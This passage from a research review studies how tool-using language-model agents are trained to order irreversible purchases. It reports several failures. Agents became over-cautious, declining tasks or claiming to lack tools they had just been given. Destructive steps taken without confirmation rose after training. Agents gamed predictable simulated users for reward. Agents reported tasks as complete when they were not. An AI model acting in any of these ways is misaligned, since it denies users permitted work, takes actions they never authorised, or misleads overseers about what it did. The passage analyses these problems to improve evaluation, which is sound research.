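| Correct runs, plus declining when similar tools don't fit | 73.9% | 64 |
| Correct runs, then preferring good steps over bad ones | 67.1% | 5 |

Kovalenko and Redchych suggest that the model had linked asking to the names of particular tools. During most of the training, the model never saw the labels, which only the checking program used. Showing it the labels, and renaming the tools in a third of the examples, helped only a little. An agent that learned to buy "the ticket" first might fail in the same way when the uncertain part of the bundle was a venue or a permit. Developers should therefore test ordering on kinds of bundle that weren't in the training data.

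Even perfect use of the labels wouldn't be enough to order a trip well. Like the reversibility ratio, they take no account of price.

### From penalties to labels

Reinforcement learning researchers were concerned about irreversible actions before these systems existed. As Kovalenko and Redchych recount, Krakovna and colleagues (2019) penalised an agent for making states unreachable. Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) steered an agent away from irreversible actions, which it learned to recognise from the order of its observations, without labels. For example, an agent that often sees an unpaid basket become a paid booking, but never sees the reverse, can infer that paying is hard to undo.

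Much of the later work on language-model agents has focused on tests and safeguards. ToolEmu (2024) uses a language model to imitate real tools, so that risky actions can be found without causing harm. Progent (2025) limits each tool call to the permissions it needs, and POLAR, the safety gate with a reversibility scale, blocks actions that are hard to undo. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool's maker mark it as read-only or destructive. These labels are only advisory, and a survey of 98,291 tools found them common but too coarse to show what a call does. EffectWorld, by contrast, uses such labels in training.

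A fixed penalty for each irreversible step would work badly for bundles. In the best order, the agent makes an average of 1.51 purchases per trip, and the plan is worth $110.40. If the penalty for each non-refundable purchase were more than about $73, the agent would do best to buy nothing. A fixed penalty can also favour the wrong order because it doesn't depend on price. It pushes the agent to try the least certain part first, even when that part costs $300 and a nearly certain one costs $20.

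### Over-caution and gaming the reward

Training an agent to hold back can make it less useful without making it safer. When Kovalenko and Redchych taught Qwen3-4B to decline tasks for which it lacked a tool, it made fewer calls in the shop, but its destructive steps without confirmation rose from 24 to 42. They describe this as if "decline" had generalised to "do less", and the model also seems to have asked less often. After the same training, the small model Falcon3-3B almost stopped using the shop's tools, with its calls per task falling from 6.2 to 0.01. It still passed 17.4% of the tasks, probably because doing nothing was sometimes correct.

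Training data can also make a model over-cautious by accident. Some public collections of tool-use examples contain stock refusals, such as "I don't have access to a tool that can do that". After training on a mix that included them, Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's basic tests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. In 255 of 400 simple tasks, the model responded that it had no access to the tool it had just been given. Removing those examples brought the score back to 84.8%. The model's results on familiar office tasks were nearly perfect throughout, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem.

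Training the model to prefer good steps over bad ones gave the fewest unconfirmed destructive steps in the shop, but also the lowest success rate in the table. The version that completed the most tasks had several times as many safety violations, so a developer who looked at only one of these measures would miss the tradeoff. Regret would put both kinds of error on the same scale, but only if the simulator penalised unauthorised purchases as well as missed trips.

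Agents can also learn to exploit simulated users. Zeng and colleagues trained two versions of a model with customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2, one with a customer whose answers were very predictable and one with a customer whose answers varied more. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher rewards during training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, that agent's score on the shop tasks peaked after 600–700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high with the original customer, so a test that reused the training simulator would not have revealed the problem. The score of the agent trained with the more varied customer did not drop sharply with either model playing the customer.

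Agents could game the proposed regret test in the same way. If the simulated user always approved within seconds, an agent would learn that questions cause no delay. If the event ticket were always the part most likely to sell out, an agent could learn to buy tickets first without comparing the odds. Developers should therefore vary the simulated users, the delays and which part is most likely to sell out. They should also calculate the score from the simulator's records of bookings and payments, because agents often report a task as complete when it isn't.
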